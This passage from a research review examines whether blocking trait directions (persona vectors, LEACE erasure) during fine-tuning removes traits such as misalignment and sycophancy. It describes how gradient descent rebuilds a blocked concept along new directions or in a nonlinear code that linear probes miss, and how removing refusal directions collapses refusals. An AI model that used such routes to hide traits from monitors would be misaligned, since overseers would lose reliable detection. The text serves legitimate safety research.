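Similar algebra applies to blocks that leave the forward computation alone and delete a direction from the gradient before it reaches the encoder. The encoder's update is again $-(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta x]^\top$, but the error now comes from the unblocked prediction. Suppose the model in the example hasn't learned to use $u$ yet, so $w = (1, 0)$. The encoder then starts writing $u$ onto the first axis at rate 0.5, as before. The block doesn't change the head's gradient, so the head starts reading $u$ from the second axis, also at rate 0.5. The model therefore learns to use $u$ along both the new and old directions.

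Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* makes the same prediction for large models. Its example is a model trained on maths written in pirate-speak that is meant to learn only the maths. According to the essay, projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns another way to express the concept. The essay presents this as a design principle, not a measured result, but it is consistent with Nadaf's finding that removing persona directions from the weight gradient barely changed broad misalignment.

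### Every layer below the block gets the signal

In a language model, suppose the block acts on the residual stream after layer $j$, and let $F$ stand for everything above it, so that $\hat{y} = F(Pr^j)$. Write $J_i$ for the derivatives of layer $i$'s output with respect to its weights $\theta_i$, and $S_i$ for the derivatives of the stream at layer $j$ with respect to the stream at layer $i$. Fel and colleagues' Proposition 2 then gives the update for any layer up to and including $j$:

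$$\dot{\theta}_i = -\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, J_i^\top S_i^\top P\,\nabla F\big]$$

Read from right to left, the formula starts with $\nabla F$, the direction in which the layers above are currently sensitive to the stream. $P$ removes the blocked part of $\nabla F$, $S_i^\top$ carries the result down from layer $j$ to layer $i$, and $J_i^\top$ converts it into a change in that layer's weights. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so $S_i$ always includes the identity matrix. Every layer below the block therefore receives $P\,\nabla F$ directly, in addition to whatever arrives through the layers in between. If a developer blocked a direction after layer 24 of a 48-layer model, the first 24 layers would receive a signal to write the concept along a different direction.

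Much less is frozen than in the two-layer model, since only the final output matrix of layer $j$ keeps its old component along the blocked directions. Earlier layers can keep writing the concept along those directions, because a later layer that is still before the block can read it and write it again along another direction.

Fel and colleagues confirmed the basic prediction in a small experiment. They trained a residual network on six wanted features and an unwanted one, with a 32-dimensional stream and a nonlinear layer on each side of the block. The best possible accuracy was 79.2% with the unwanted feature and 60.8% without it. After 10,000 steps, they projected out the direction that covaried with the unwanted feature and kept training. Within 100 more steps, a refitted linear probe could read the feature almost perfectly from the projected stream, and the network was back at its best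 possible accuracy.

The choice of direction mattered. Projecting out the weight vector of a linear probe instead didn't lower accuracy, and a new linear probe could still read the feature perfectly. The block hadn't removed the feature, so there was nothing to rebuild.

An older experiment found that language models can also relearn a concept after losing many neurons. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned small models to recognise names in text. They ranked neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and retrained. In DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, the F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two passes through the data. The concept came back in earlier layers than before, often in neurons that had already responded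 to related concepts and now responded to a blend of the two. This is only a loose parallel, because removing half the neurons is very different from blocking one direction.

### Why the rebuilt concept mixes with wanted features

In the worked example, $c$ and $u$ had separate axes before the block but share one afterwards, because the update to $W$ is the single direction $Pw$ multiplied by a list of numbers, one per input. That step can therefore change the encoder's output only along $Pw$, which the head already uses to read the wanted features.

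This makes a second block more damaging than the first. Suppose a developer finds that $u$ has returned, recomputes the direction along which the encoder's output varies with $u$, and moves the block there. In the example where the head is also trained, the encoder writes $u$ along $(0.47, 1)$, which now has a component along the axis that holds $c$. Projecting this direction out removes $u$ completely, but it also shrinks the coefficient on $c$, so the prediction goes from $c + 0.5u$ to about $0.63c$. The loss rises to 0.19, compared with 0.125 just after the first block.

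Fel and colleagues saw the same mixing of wanted and unwanted directions in their residual network. A fresh projection during the first 1,000 steps of rebuilding cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, well below the 60.8% possible without the unwanted feature. The mixing was partly temporary. As the head kept changing, the directions slowly moved apart, and a fresh projection during the last 2,000 of 6,000 steps left accuracy at 57% to 60%. Waiting before refitting the projection may therefore preserve more of the wanted features, but the model keeps using the concept in the meantime. Refitting very often can also push the concept into a nonlinear encoding.

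The amount of mixing varies a lot in larger models. Fel and colleagues measured it as the cosine between the current direction of an unwanted concept and the direction of a wanted one (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for identical ones). They trained two image classifiers to ignore backgrounds, refitting LEACE at every step. The cosine between the background and bird directions rose from 0.14 to 0.44 in one classifier and from 0.04 to 0.39 in the other. They also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model, on pairs of better and worse answers while penalising its dependence on a sycophancy direction. The new part of the sycophancy direction stayed nearly perpendicular to the direction separating better from worse answers, with a cosine below 0.05. They don't establish why the language model differed. This may be because its activations have many more dimensions, which leaves more room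 for separate directions, but the task and the type of block also differed.

### A test on bird photographs

The best demonstration of re-encoding in a large pretrained network comes from image classification. Fel and colleagues built their own version of Waterbirds, a benchmark for telling landbirds from waterbirds. In their 2,066 training images, every landbird appeared on land and every waterbird on water, so a model could fit the labels using either the bird or the background. Each test bird appeared on both kinds of background. The main measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. Ordinary training reached only 51.6%.

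They fine-tuned all the weights of DINOv2, a pretrained vision model. To find the background direction, they placed each of 64 other birds on both backgrounds and took the difference between the average activations for the two backgrounds. They penalised the classifier's dependence on that direction. A penalty is less strict than a projection, though in a linear model a very strong penalty has the same effect on training.

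Fel and colleagues tracked the background direction by recomputing it during training. It barely moved without a penalty, but when a penalty was fixed on the original direction, it moved steadily away from that direction. The fixed penalty still raised worst-group accuracy, even though the background was partly moving out of its reach.

Movement alone doesn't show that the classifier was using the background along the new direction. Better evidence comes from runs that refreshed the penalty by recomputing the direction every 50, 500 or 5,000 steps and moving the penalty onto it, with ten runs for each interval. The dependence of the classifier's output on the *current* background direction fell sharply after each refresh. With the 5,000-step interval, it then grew back until the next refresh, when accuracy temporarily dropped further. With the 50-step interval, the refreshes kept up with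 the regrowth, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first refresh and stayed there.

On this theory, a single refresh isn't enough because moving the penalty onto the new direction stops the classifier from using the background again. The loss is then higher than it would be with the background, so gradient descent starts rebuilding the concept along another direction. The right refresh interval depends on the learning rate and the size of that gap in the loss, so other developers can't assume that 50 steps will work for them.

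Blocking the background in this experiment is easier than blocking a trait in a language model, for two reasons. First, the bird predicts the label just as well as the background does, so the classifier could bring its training loss back down by learning to use the bird. Second, the refresh runs used the variant of the penalty that training can also satisfy by shrinking the background component. In another set of DINOv2 runs with this penalty and a refreshed direction, the AUROC of refitted linear and nonlinear probes for the background fell from 0.98 to 0.84. The network had therefore lost some information about the background, and the same effect may explain some of the accuracy gain in the refresh runs.

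Fel and colleagues work at Goodfire, which develops methods for steering training with interpretability tools and sells a platform for this. The company therefore has a commercial interest in showing that such methods work. That hardly matters for the two propositions, since anyone can check them, but it is a reason to want other groups to repeat the experiments.

### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the task loss keeps rewarding the concept, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\delta u]$ in the formula isn't zero. If other features predict the training data equally well, the pressure to rebuild the concept disappears once the model has learned to use them. For a trait such as malice, this depends on whether the model can fit the fine-tuning data without becoming malicious. It might, for example, learn to give bad medical advice as a narrow habit. But if only malice explains the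 data, blocking one direction works against the loss throughout training.

The layers below the block must also be able to change. When Fel and colleagues froze DINOv2 and trained only the classifier on top, the representation of the background couldn't move, and all seven versions of their penalty reached worst-group accuracy above 94% with a direction computed once. LoRA adapters probably don't restrict the layers enough to prevent the concept from moving. The update that rebuilds the concept in the two-layer model has rank one, so even the smallest adapter could represent it.

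Finally, training has to continue long enough. How much a short run helps to limit rebuilding depends on how well the wanted features can stand in for the unwanted one. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between $u$ and the combination of wanted features that best predicts it. After the block, the model can bring its loss back down by using that combination or by rebuilding $u$. Fel and colleagues solved a simplified version of this problem in which the model learns both equally fast. In this version, the model does both at first, then slowly shifts weight from the combination back to $u$.

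With $\rho = 0.95$, stopping at the best moment leaves only 2% of the extra loss, and the model relies on $u$ about 53% as much as it originally did. If $u$ were independent of the wanted features, recovering the same share of the loss would bring reliance back to about 85%. With $\rho = 0.5$, the corresponding figures from their formulas are 62% and 67%, so stopping early gains almost nothing. In every case, training to convergence brings reliance back to 100%. In a real fine-tuning run, a block may therefore appear to hold only because the run was short, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that misalignment returned when they trained for longer.

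### What the toy model leaves out

In the two-layer model, the concept has its own direction before the block, and the block covers that direction completely. Fel and colleagues had to build in the separate direction, because a two-layer linear network trained from small random weights would put $c$ and $u$ on the same direction from the start. Large pretrained models often spread one concept over several directions instead. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares two ways of making a classifier ignore a misleading concept in photographs of celebrities. Projecting out one direction scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement, while training on images edited to change the concept scored 70.6. The paper attributes the difference to redundant directions that the projection leaves in place. Later layers can use these directions without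 gradient descent having to rebuild the concept.

The unwanted feature in the toy model also varies between examples, whereas nearly every answer in narrow fine-tuning data may show the trait, which makes it more like a constant shift in the model's character. The algebra still works if $u$ equals 1 for every example, and the encoder then learns a constant offset along $Pw$. But a constant offset is a crude model of a persona, which affects different answers in different ways.

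In practice, the old encoding is unlikely to stay exactly frozen, because real training runs don't use plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's gradient separately, so its steps can have a component along the blocked direction even when the gradient has none. Weight decay gradually shrinks all weights, including those that hold the old encoding. But neither Adam nor weight decay removes the pressure to build a new encoding.

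The largest gap is that the propositions give the direction of the gradient just after the block but don't predict how many steps a model with billions of weights needs before the concept is useful again. Nadaf's projection run suggests that this may not happen quickly. The loss put strong pressure on training to get around the projection, but by the end of the run the model hadn't recovered even the narrow behaviour that the training data directly rewarded.

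## When does the rebuilt concept become nonlinear?

To stop a blocked concept from returning along a new direction, Fel and colleagues kept finding and blocking new directions throughout the training of a small residual network. Refitting the blocked directions frequently prevented the network from rebuilding the concept linearly, but the network kept using the concept through a nonlinear encoding.

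### How often the block is refitted

They used a network like the one in which an unwanted feature $u$ had returned linearly, with a layer of ReLU units on each side of the projection. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise.) This time, they recomputed the blocked direction every $K$ steps during 6,000 steps of further training.

For each $K$, they measured $R^2$, the share of the variation in $u$ that a refitted probe could predict from the projected stream. They also measured task accuracy just after a fresh erasure, which shows how much the network depends on a linear encoding. The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with $u$ and 65.2% without it.

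When refits were at least 20 steps apart, the network had time to rebuild $u$ linearly between them. A linear probe recovered $u$ with an $R^2$ of 0.90 to 0.93, and a fresh erasure cut accuracy to about 50%, which is chance. This is lower than the accuracy without access to $u$, because the rebuilt direction also carries some of the wanted features, which the erasure removes.

With refits every 10 steps or fewer, the linear probe could barely read $u$ ($R^2$ of at most 0.014), but accuracy after a fresh erasure stayed at 80%. A nonlinear probe read $u$ with an $R^2$ of 0.99. A developer who checked only with linear probes would have concluded that the block had worked.

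This comparison used one random seed, and the boundary between 10 and 20 steps isn't fixed. In a separate experiment with five seeds, refitting every 20 steps also produced a nonlinear encoding, but it took longer. For the first 500 steps, the network kept rebuilding $u$ linearly. Between steps 600 and 800, accuracy after a fresh erasure rose in every seed to within one percentage point of the task's 79.2% maximum and stayed there. The linear probe's $R^2$ just before a refit fell to between 0.12 and 0.27, while a nonlinear probe's reached about 0.95. Fel and colleagues don't explain why refitting every 20 steps gave different results in the two experiments.

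The interval between refits matters because the linear and nonlinear encodings grow at different rates. The linear encoding grows quickly because the layers above already read the directions on which it forms. The nonlinear encoding grows slowly because strengthening it barely lowers the loss until the layer above can decode it, and training does little to make that layer decode it while it is weak. Each refit erases only the linear encoding, so frequent refits keep that encoding weak while the nonlinear one continues to grow. In the one-seed experiment, the nonlinear encoding grew from about 4% of the stream's overall size to about 29%.

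### How a ReLU layer forms a product

The nonlinear encoding is roughly the unwanted feature multiplied by a wanted one. Fel and colleagues call it a product code, and a single ReLU unit already contains most of it. Take a unit that receives the sum of a wanted feature $c$ and the unwanted feature $u$:

| | Output if $u = 1$ | Output if $u = -1$ | Effect of $u$ (half the difference) | Effect minus its average |
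|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 2$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | +½ |
| $c = -2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | −½ |

The unit passes on all of $u$ when $c$ is 2 and none of it when $c$ is −2. On average it passes on half of $u$. A linear probe can read this average effect, and a linear erasure can remove it. The last column shows what remains, half of $u$ with a sign that depends on $c$.

In general, the part of the unit's output that changes sign with $u$ is

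$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(u + m(c,u)\big), \qquad m(c,u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|c+u| - |c-u|\big) = \frac{cu}{\max(|c|,|u|)}$$

The term $m$ has the same sign as the product $cu$. If $c$ and $u$ are independent and symmetric around zero, $m$ is uncorrelated with both.

Each unit in a layer writes its output along its own direction in the stream. The linear terms from all the units add up to one vector times $u$, and the block projects out that vector's direction. This single projection removes every linear term, but the $m$ terms remain along other directions. A later layer that also has access to $c$ can recover $u$ by multiplying by $c$ again, because $c \times cu = c^2u$ has the same sign as $u$.

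On its own, one unit gives a crude product. Its $m$ tracks the size of $u$ only while $u$ is smaller than $c$, and beyond that it records just the sign. Proposition 3 shows that a layer of many units does better. Suppose the units weight $c$ by different amounts $s$, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the next linear map weights each unit's output by the same $s$. The average is then

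$$\mathbb{E}\big[s\, m(sc, u)\big] = c\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{u}{\sqrt{2}\,|c|}\right) \approx \frac{cu}{\sqrt{(\pi/2)\,c^2 + u^2}}$$

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and the approximation is within 12%. Averaging has replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one, leaving the product of $c$ and $u$ divided by a measure of their overall size. The trained network's encoding was close to this form. In the five-seed experiment, $u$ times a weighted combination of the six wanted features, divided by the length of the input vector, explained 92% to 94% of the variance in the part of the stream that changed sign with $u$.

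Proposition 4 shows how much of this form the network had to adopt. Assume again that $u$ is symmetric and independent of the wanted features, and that the block has just removed the covariance direction. Split the projected stream $h$ into a part $h_{\text{even}}$, which stays the same when $u$ changes sign, and a part $h_{\text{odd}}$, which changes sign with it. Then:

- $h_{\text{even}}$ contains no information about whether $u$ is positive or negative;
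- $h_{\text{odd}}$ has zero covariance with $u$;
- if the network has no bias terms, $h_{\text{odd}} = u\,g(x/\lVert x \rVert)$ for some function $g$ of the input's direction, with $\mathbb{E}[u^2 g] = 0$.

The last condition would force a constant $g$ to be zero. So to keep the sign of $u$, the network has to make $g$ vary with the wanted features, and the encoding has to mix $u$ with them. A network with bias terms has other options, such as turning $u$ into $u^3 - 3u$, which is uncorrelated with $u$ when $u$ is normally distributed. But when Fel and colleagues included biases, training left them almost unused.

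A ReLU layer can contain a product code before any training. In an untrained version of the network, with the covariance direction projected out, a linear probe recovered nothing about $u$, but a nonlinear probe reached an $R^2$ of 0.94 to 0.95. Training with frequent refits made this existing code about three times stronger and trained the layer above to use it. A nonlinear probe that finds a concept after a block may therefore be detecting a code that was present before training.

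### Information the model can't use

Whether a product code affects the output depends on the layers above it. Lemma 1 covers the case where the rest of the model is linear. Just after an exact projection, with squared loss and the wanted features fitted perfectly, the error $\delta$ on a given input averages $-\beta u$, with $\beta$ as before. For any linear head $w$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\, w^\top h_{\text{odd}}\big] = -\beta\, w^\top \mathbb{E}\big[u\, h_{\text{odd}}\big] = 0$$

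The right-hand side is zero because $h_{\text{odd}}$ has no covariance with $u$. The output of any linear head on the code is therefore uncorrelated with the error, so using it can't lower the loss.

Fel and colleagues checked this by removing the nonlinear layer above the projection and refitting every 10 steps. A nonlinear probe could still read $u$ from the stream, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but accuracy fell to 50%. With five seeds and refits every 20 steps, accuracy also fell to chance after about 600 steps. The network ended up worse than one that never had $u$, because every refit also removed some of the wanted features.

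The stream in this control contains almost complete information about $u$, but none of it helps the model do its task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues tested whether language models use a feature by removing its linearly readable directions and measuring the change in performance. Removing directions wouldn't disable a product code.

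A model may start using information again after training has taught it not to. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They next trained it to stop reporting one of the features, which shared an axis with another feature. When they kept the compression step fixed, the output's AUROC for detecting the feature fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring only that output's bias, a single number, brought it back to 0.820. When they let the compression step train at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias did not help, and a linear probe on the four numbers was also close to chance. More flexible predictors could still find some information about the feature. So two models can both stop reporting a feature while differing a lot in how easily later training could bring the behaviour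 back.

### LEACE inside a vision model

Some evidence of nonlinear encoding comes from DINOv2, a large pretrained network. Fel and colleagues trained all the model's weights on their bird photographs while applying LEACE to the background concept at layer 9.

| Probe for the background at layer 9 | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original direction | 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | 0.59 |
| Original and refitted nonlinear probes | above 0.98 |

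Within two layers, both linear probes could read the background again. At layer 9 itself, the activations for land and water backgrounds had the same mean but spread out in different directions. The layers above could turn that difference back into a linear one, as the theory predicts. Fel and colleagues caution that this shows information in the covariance of the activations, not the exact product code of the small network.

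It's less clear that training moved the background there. The original nonlinear probe kept working, which suggests that much of the nonlinear information existed before the block. The experiment also doesn't directly show that the classifier used it. Penalizing the classifier's dependence on the background at the same layer gave better worst-group accuracy than LEACE and the other erasure methods. We would expect this if the classifier still relied on the erased background, but other explanations are possible.

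At the last layer, by contrast, the erasure methods removed the original direction and also left the nonlinear probe unable to detect the background. The classifier on top was a three-layer nonlinear network, so it could in principle have learned to read a product code. Lemma 1 implies that such a code is useful only with a nonlinear reader, but this result suggests that having one isn't enough to make the code appear.

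### Traits in language models

Language models have the components needed to decode a product code. Most of their layers feed into later nonlinear layers, and many current models use gated units, which multiply two functions of the activation. A gated unit could therefore decode a product more easily than a ReLU layer can.

Without a block, though, the information that models use seems to be largely linear. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) applied LEACE to transformers trained for translation and semantic parsing, and concluded that most of the syntactic information they used lay in linear subspaces. But *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) found that language models represent some beliefs along curved surfaces, and that pushing activations in a straight line often takes them off those surfaces. These models were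 trained without a block, so a nonlinear encoding isn't by itself a sign that a trait has moved.

The harmfulness experiments of Fel and colleagues are the most relevant test on a language model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited to stop refusing requests. In some runs, the loss penalised a linear probe's harmfulness score, with gradients flowing through the activations, and they refitted the probe after every update. If the small network's results carried over to language models, we would expect a nonlinear encoding in these runs.

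Training Mistral with a harmfulness penalty changed the linear encoding of harmfulness, but there was little sign that the encoding became nonlinear. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC had fallen to 0.30, so it usually ranked harmful answers below safe ones. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87 across the layers. A nonlinear probe improved on them by only 0.02 to 0.04, and by about as much in a control run without the penalty.

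This is evidence against the idea that frequent refitting always leads to nonlinear encoding, but it has important limits. Each setting used one seed. Unlike a fresh erasure, a penalty on a probe's score doesn't remove all linear information, so a linear encoding could survive. More importantly, the training objective didn't reward harmful answers, so these models could satisfy the penalty by answering harmlessly, whereas the small network needed $u$ to do its task well. The researchers also ran the probes on existing answers fed to the model, so the probes measured whether the model could recognise harm, which a harmless model should also be able to do.

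The sycophancy experiment on OLMo 3 provides even less evidence on this question. Fel and colleagues recomputed the penalised direction every 10 steps for 975 steps, and a refitted linear probe could still identify sycophancy perfectly. But the model could satisfy their penalty on dependence while keeping the concept linearly encoded.

Neither experiment repeated the condition that produced a nonlinear code in the small network, where erasure kept removing a concept that the task kept rewarding. Fel and colleagues say they know of no earlier work on training any kind of network under repeated linear erasure. For now, the evidence for nonlinear relocation of traits comes mainly from the small network and, more loosely, from DINOv2.

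Judging by the small network, if a persona vector is computed once and blocked throughout fine-tuning, the trait is more likely to be re-encoded linearly than nonlinearly. When the network's block stayed fixed, the nonlinear code shrank because the rebuilt linear encoding made it unnecessary. A nonlinear encoding is a greater risk if the developer keeps recomputing the persona vector. Even then, the analogy to the small network is weaker if almost every training answer shows the trait. A product code is useful for signaling to later layers *when* $u$ is present, but if the trait is always present in training, those layers could learn to produce it without any signal from earlier layers.

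### What evidence of nonlinear relocation would look like

A convincing experiment would start by testing behaviour. After training a model under a block that they keep refitting, the developer would apply a newly fitted linear erasure at the blocked layer and check whether the model still shows the trait in coherent answers outside the training domain. If it does, the trait doesn't depend on linear information at that layer. Probes alone can't establish this. For example, *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) tests LEACE in a language model with newly fitted linear probes and separate data for fitting and testing, but generates no answers after the erasure, so it claims only that the concept became harder to read linearly.

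At the blocked layer, a refitted linear probe should then be near chance on new examples while a nonlinear one succeeds. If a linear probe can read the trait again a few layers later, that would support the idea that the model is decoding it. The nonlinear probe needs controls. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a sufficiently flexible probe can succeed through its own expressive power, so one should check how well the same probe does on randomly assigned labels. One should also run it, after the same kind of erasure, on the original model and on a model fine-tuned without a block. Networks can contain product codes from the start, so only an increase over these controls would suggest that training had strengthened one.

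Showing that the model *uses* the code is harder. The usual causal test for a persona vector is to add or remove it, but no single vector can reverse $u$ in a product code, because the required change depends on $c$. The autoencoder that Simai and colleagues built for erasing concepts could provide another test. Changing the concept label given to its decoder produces the representation that the input would have had with a different value of the concept. One could train such an autoencoder at the blocked layer, switch the label from "malicious" to "not malicious" while the model answers, and check whether the malicious behavior stops. Switching an unrelated label should not stop it. No published result of this kind seems to exist for a blocked trait.

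Erasing quadratic as well as linear information might not reliably remove a trait from a product code, if one were found there. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), the linear method LEACE reliably made features harder for networks to learn, but all the quadratic erasure methods backfired in some way. Even a quadratic method that worked as intended would cover only products of two features, and Fel and colleagues point out that their analysis does not rule out a model using interactions among several.

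## Does a trait have more than one route inside a language model?

Gradient descent can build a new encoding for a blocked trait, but the trait should move more easily if the model already has another route to the same behaviour. A route here means the components that write a signal into the residual stream and the later components that turn that signal into words. Two directions at the same layer may belong to separate routes, or they may feed the same later components.

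Most of the evidence on how many routes a trait has comes from models trained with no route blocked. It shows which route gradient descent uses when all are available, but gradient descent may use a different one if that route is blocked.

### Evidence for a shared route

In 2025, Soligo and colleagues made the best-known case for a shared route to emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed a misalignment direction for each of several models fine-tuned on different bad data. The cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so the similarity is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

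Nadaf found signs that part of this shared structure exists before fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the original model twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing a careful speaker. Because the response was identical, any difference in its activations had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf repeated this in four domains, including code, and extracted a four-dimensional subspace for each. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. Adding the shared persona signal to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

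Similar directions could still come from different components. Haseeb and Tahir (2026) looked for these components in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on bad medical, financial and extreme-sports advice, and computed a misalignment direction for each copy at layer 23. Attention in each layer consists of several heads, and each head adds its own output to the residual stream. Haseeb and Tahir copied the output of one head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original, and measured how far this turned the original's activation toward the misalignment direction.

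They ranked 368 heads this way for each model, and three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. If each top five were chosen at random, the expected number of heads on all three lists would be about 0.001.

The heads also affected behaviour. While each fine-tuned model answered questions, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

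| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

In another test, they copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another. On average, this restored between 59% and 119% of the effect that the second model's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. So the heads seem to function similarly in all three models.

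This is good evidence for a shared route, but it comes from one base model, one training seed and nine test prompts. The route also accounts for only part of the medical model's misalignment, since more than half survived the replacement. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports a similar concentration for persona vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. In one layer of each model, three heads contribute far more than the others, although which of the three has the largest effect depends on the trait.

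If a trait depends on a few heads, those heads are a natural place to block it. But Haseeb and Tahir changed the heads only after training had finished. If they had replaced the heads throughout fine-tuning, training would have pushed other heads to take over.

### Evidence against a shared route

The fine-tuned models that Haseeb and Tahir compared were all trained on bad answers to requests for advice. Li and colleagues suspected that this format explained much of the convergence, so they compared directions from models trained on other kinds of data. They used insecure code, and also rewrote existing datasets as code while keeping the content. In one dataset, the assistant claims unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the rewritten version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music, and the function returns its original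 answer.

| Model | Fine-tuning datasets compared | Mean cosine between directions |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
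| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice, which had given misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

If the insecure-code direction had nothing to do with misalignment in the medical model, removing it should have changed little. The rise in misaligned answers suggests that the direction had some other role there, perhaps helping to suppress such answers. Incoherence doesn't explain the rise, because the count includes only coherent answers. But this result comes from one pair of datasets on one model, and a comparison with removing random directions would show how unusual the rise is.

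Low cosines don't prove that the routes are separate, either. A misalignment direction is an average difference between two sets of answers, and Haseeb and Tahir point out that theirs may also capture differences in content or style. Two models could differ in those ways and still rely on the same heads. Their comparison also didn't include a model trained on insecure code, so it can't show whether the routes are separate.

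Li and colleagues also dispute the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. They measured each test prompt's distance from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activation space. Four models fine-tuned on insecure code gave less evil answers to more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.75 between distance and evilness. The average correlation was −0.08 when they instead instructed the original models to be evil, and +0.43 when they gave them eight examples of evil answers.

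Persona vectors come from prompts that ask for the trait, so blocking one may miss part of the misalignment if fine-tuning produces it in a different way. However, the correlations for instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, so results varied widely around the averages. The same pattern could also appear if fine-tuning strengthened an ordinary evil persona mostly on prompts that resemble the training data.

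The two findings can be reconciled because they concern different stages of training. Nadaf found that code shares the persona subspace in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned, whereas Li and colleagues compared the directions that appeared after fine-tuning. A model could have a shared representation of reckless speakers and still learn misalignment from insecure code mostly by another route. Misalignment from different advice datasets probably uses largely the same route, but it's unclear whether misalignment from code does. If a developer takes a direction from one dataset and blocks it while training on another, that direction may not cover the trait.

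### One trait name, several directions

Sometimes a trait has several directions because its name covers several behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, sycophantic praise and genuine agreement, and finds that each has its own direction. Adding one of these directions to the activations while the model answers (steering) can change the matching behaviour without disrupting the others. So if a developer blocks a direction computed from sycophantic agreement and the model starts to flatter users, the reason may be that the block never covered flattery, not that the trait moved.

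Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed refusal directions for 11 sets of prompts, covering cases such as harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B-it, typical cosines between these directions were only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them raised the model's refusal rate in much the same way, on both harmless and harmful prompts. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced.

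Removing a direction was more selective than adding one. When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusal more broadly. Using sparse autoencoders, they found a core of latents that many kinds of refusal share, along with others specific to particular kinds. A direction can therefore be enough to produce a behaviour even when other representations also carry it, and a block needs to cover all of them.

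Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason for caution about directions chosen by their effects. For small changes, adding a vector $v$ to an activation changes the output by about $Jv$, where $J$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. If some other vector $v_0$ has no effect on the output, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

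$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and the two vectors $v$ and $v + v_0$ steer the model equally well. They can still differ a lot as blocks. Suppose $v$ and $v_0$ are perpendicular and have the same length. Projecting $v + v_0$ out of an activation equal to $v$ leaves $\tfrac{1}{2}(v - v_0)$, which still has half the original effect on the output. A developer who tested both vectors only by steering would have no way to tell which would make the better block.

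In one study, adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector barely changed its measured effect on any of five traits. This is weak evidence for separate routes, because the altered vector still contains all of the original. The study also found that steering vectors from two extraction methods had similar effects, despite cosine similarities between −0.54 and 0.32. But the effects would also be similar if neither vector did much.

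A trait's direction can also depend on the model's persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* recomputes trait vectors after prompting models to adopt different personas. The representation of a trait such as assertiveness varies with the persona, and this variation goes along with differences in how well probes and steering work. Developers usually compute persona vectors on the default assistant. If fine-tuning changes the model's persona, the vector may become less accurate even if nothing has pushed the trait away from it. A low reading on the old vector and a high one on a refitted vector could then reflect the change of persona rather than a shift caused by the block. Comparing the model with one fine-tuned without the block would help distinguish these explanations, since that model's persona should change too.

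### Removed concepts that came back

Before persona vectors existed, researchers studied the return of removed concepts. In pruning experiments on DistilBERT by Lo and colleagues, place names came back in neurons that had held related concepts. One such neuron initially responded most strongly to words including "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining, its top words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight passes, "Maltese" and "Malaysian" led the list, and "Bronze" was back on it.

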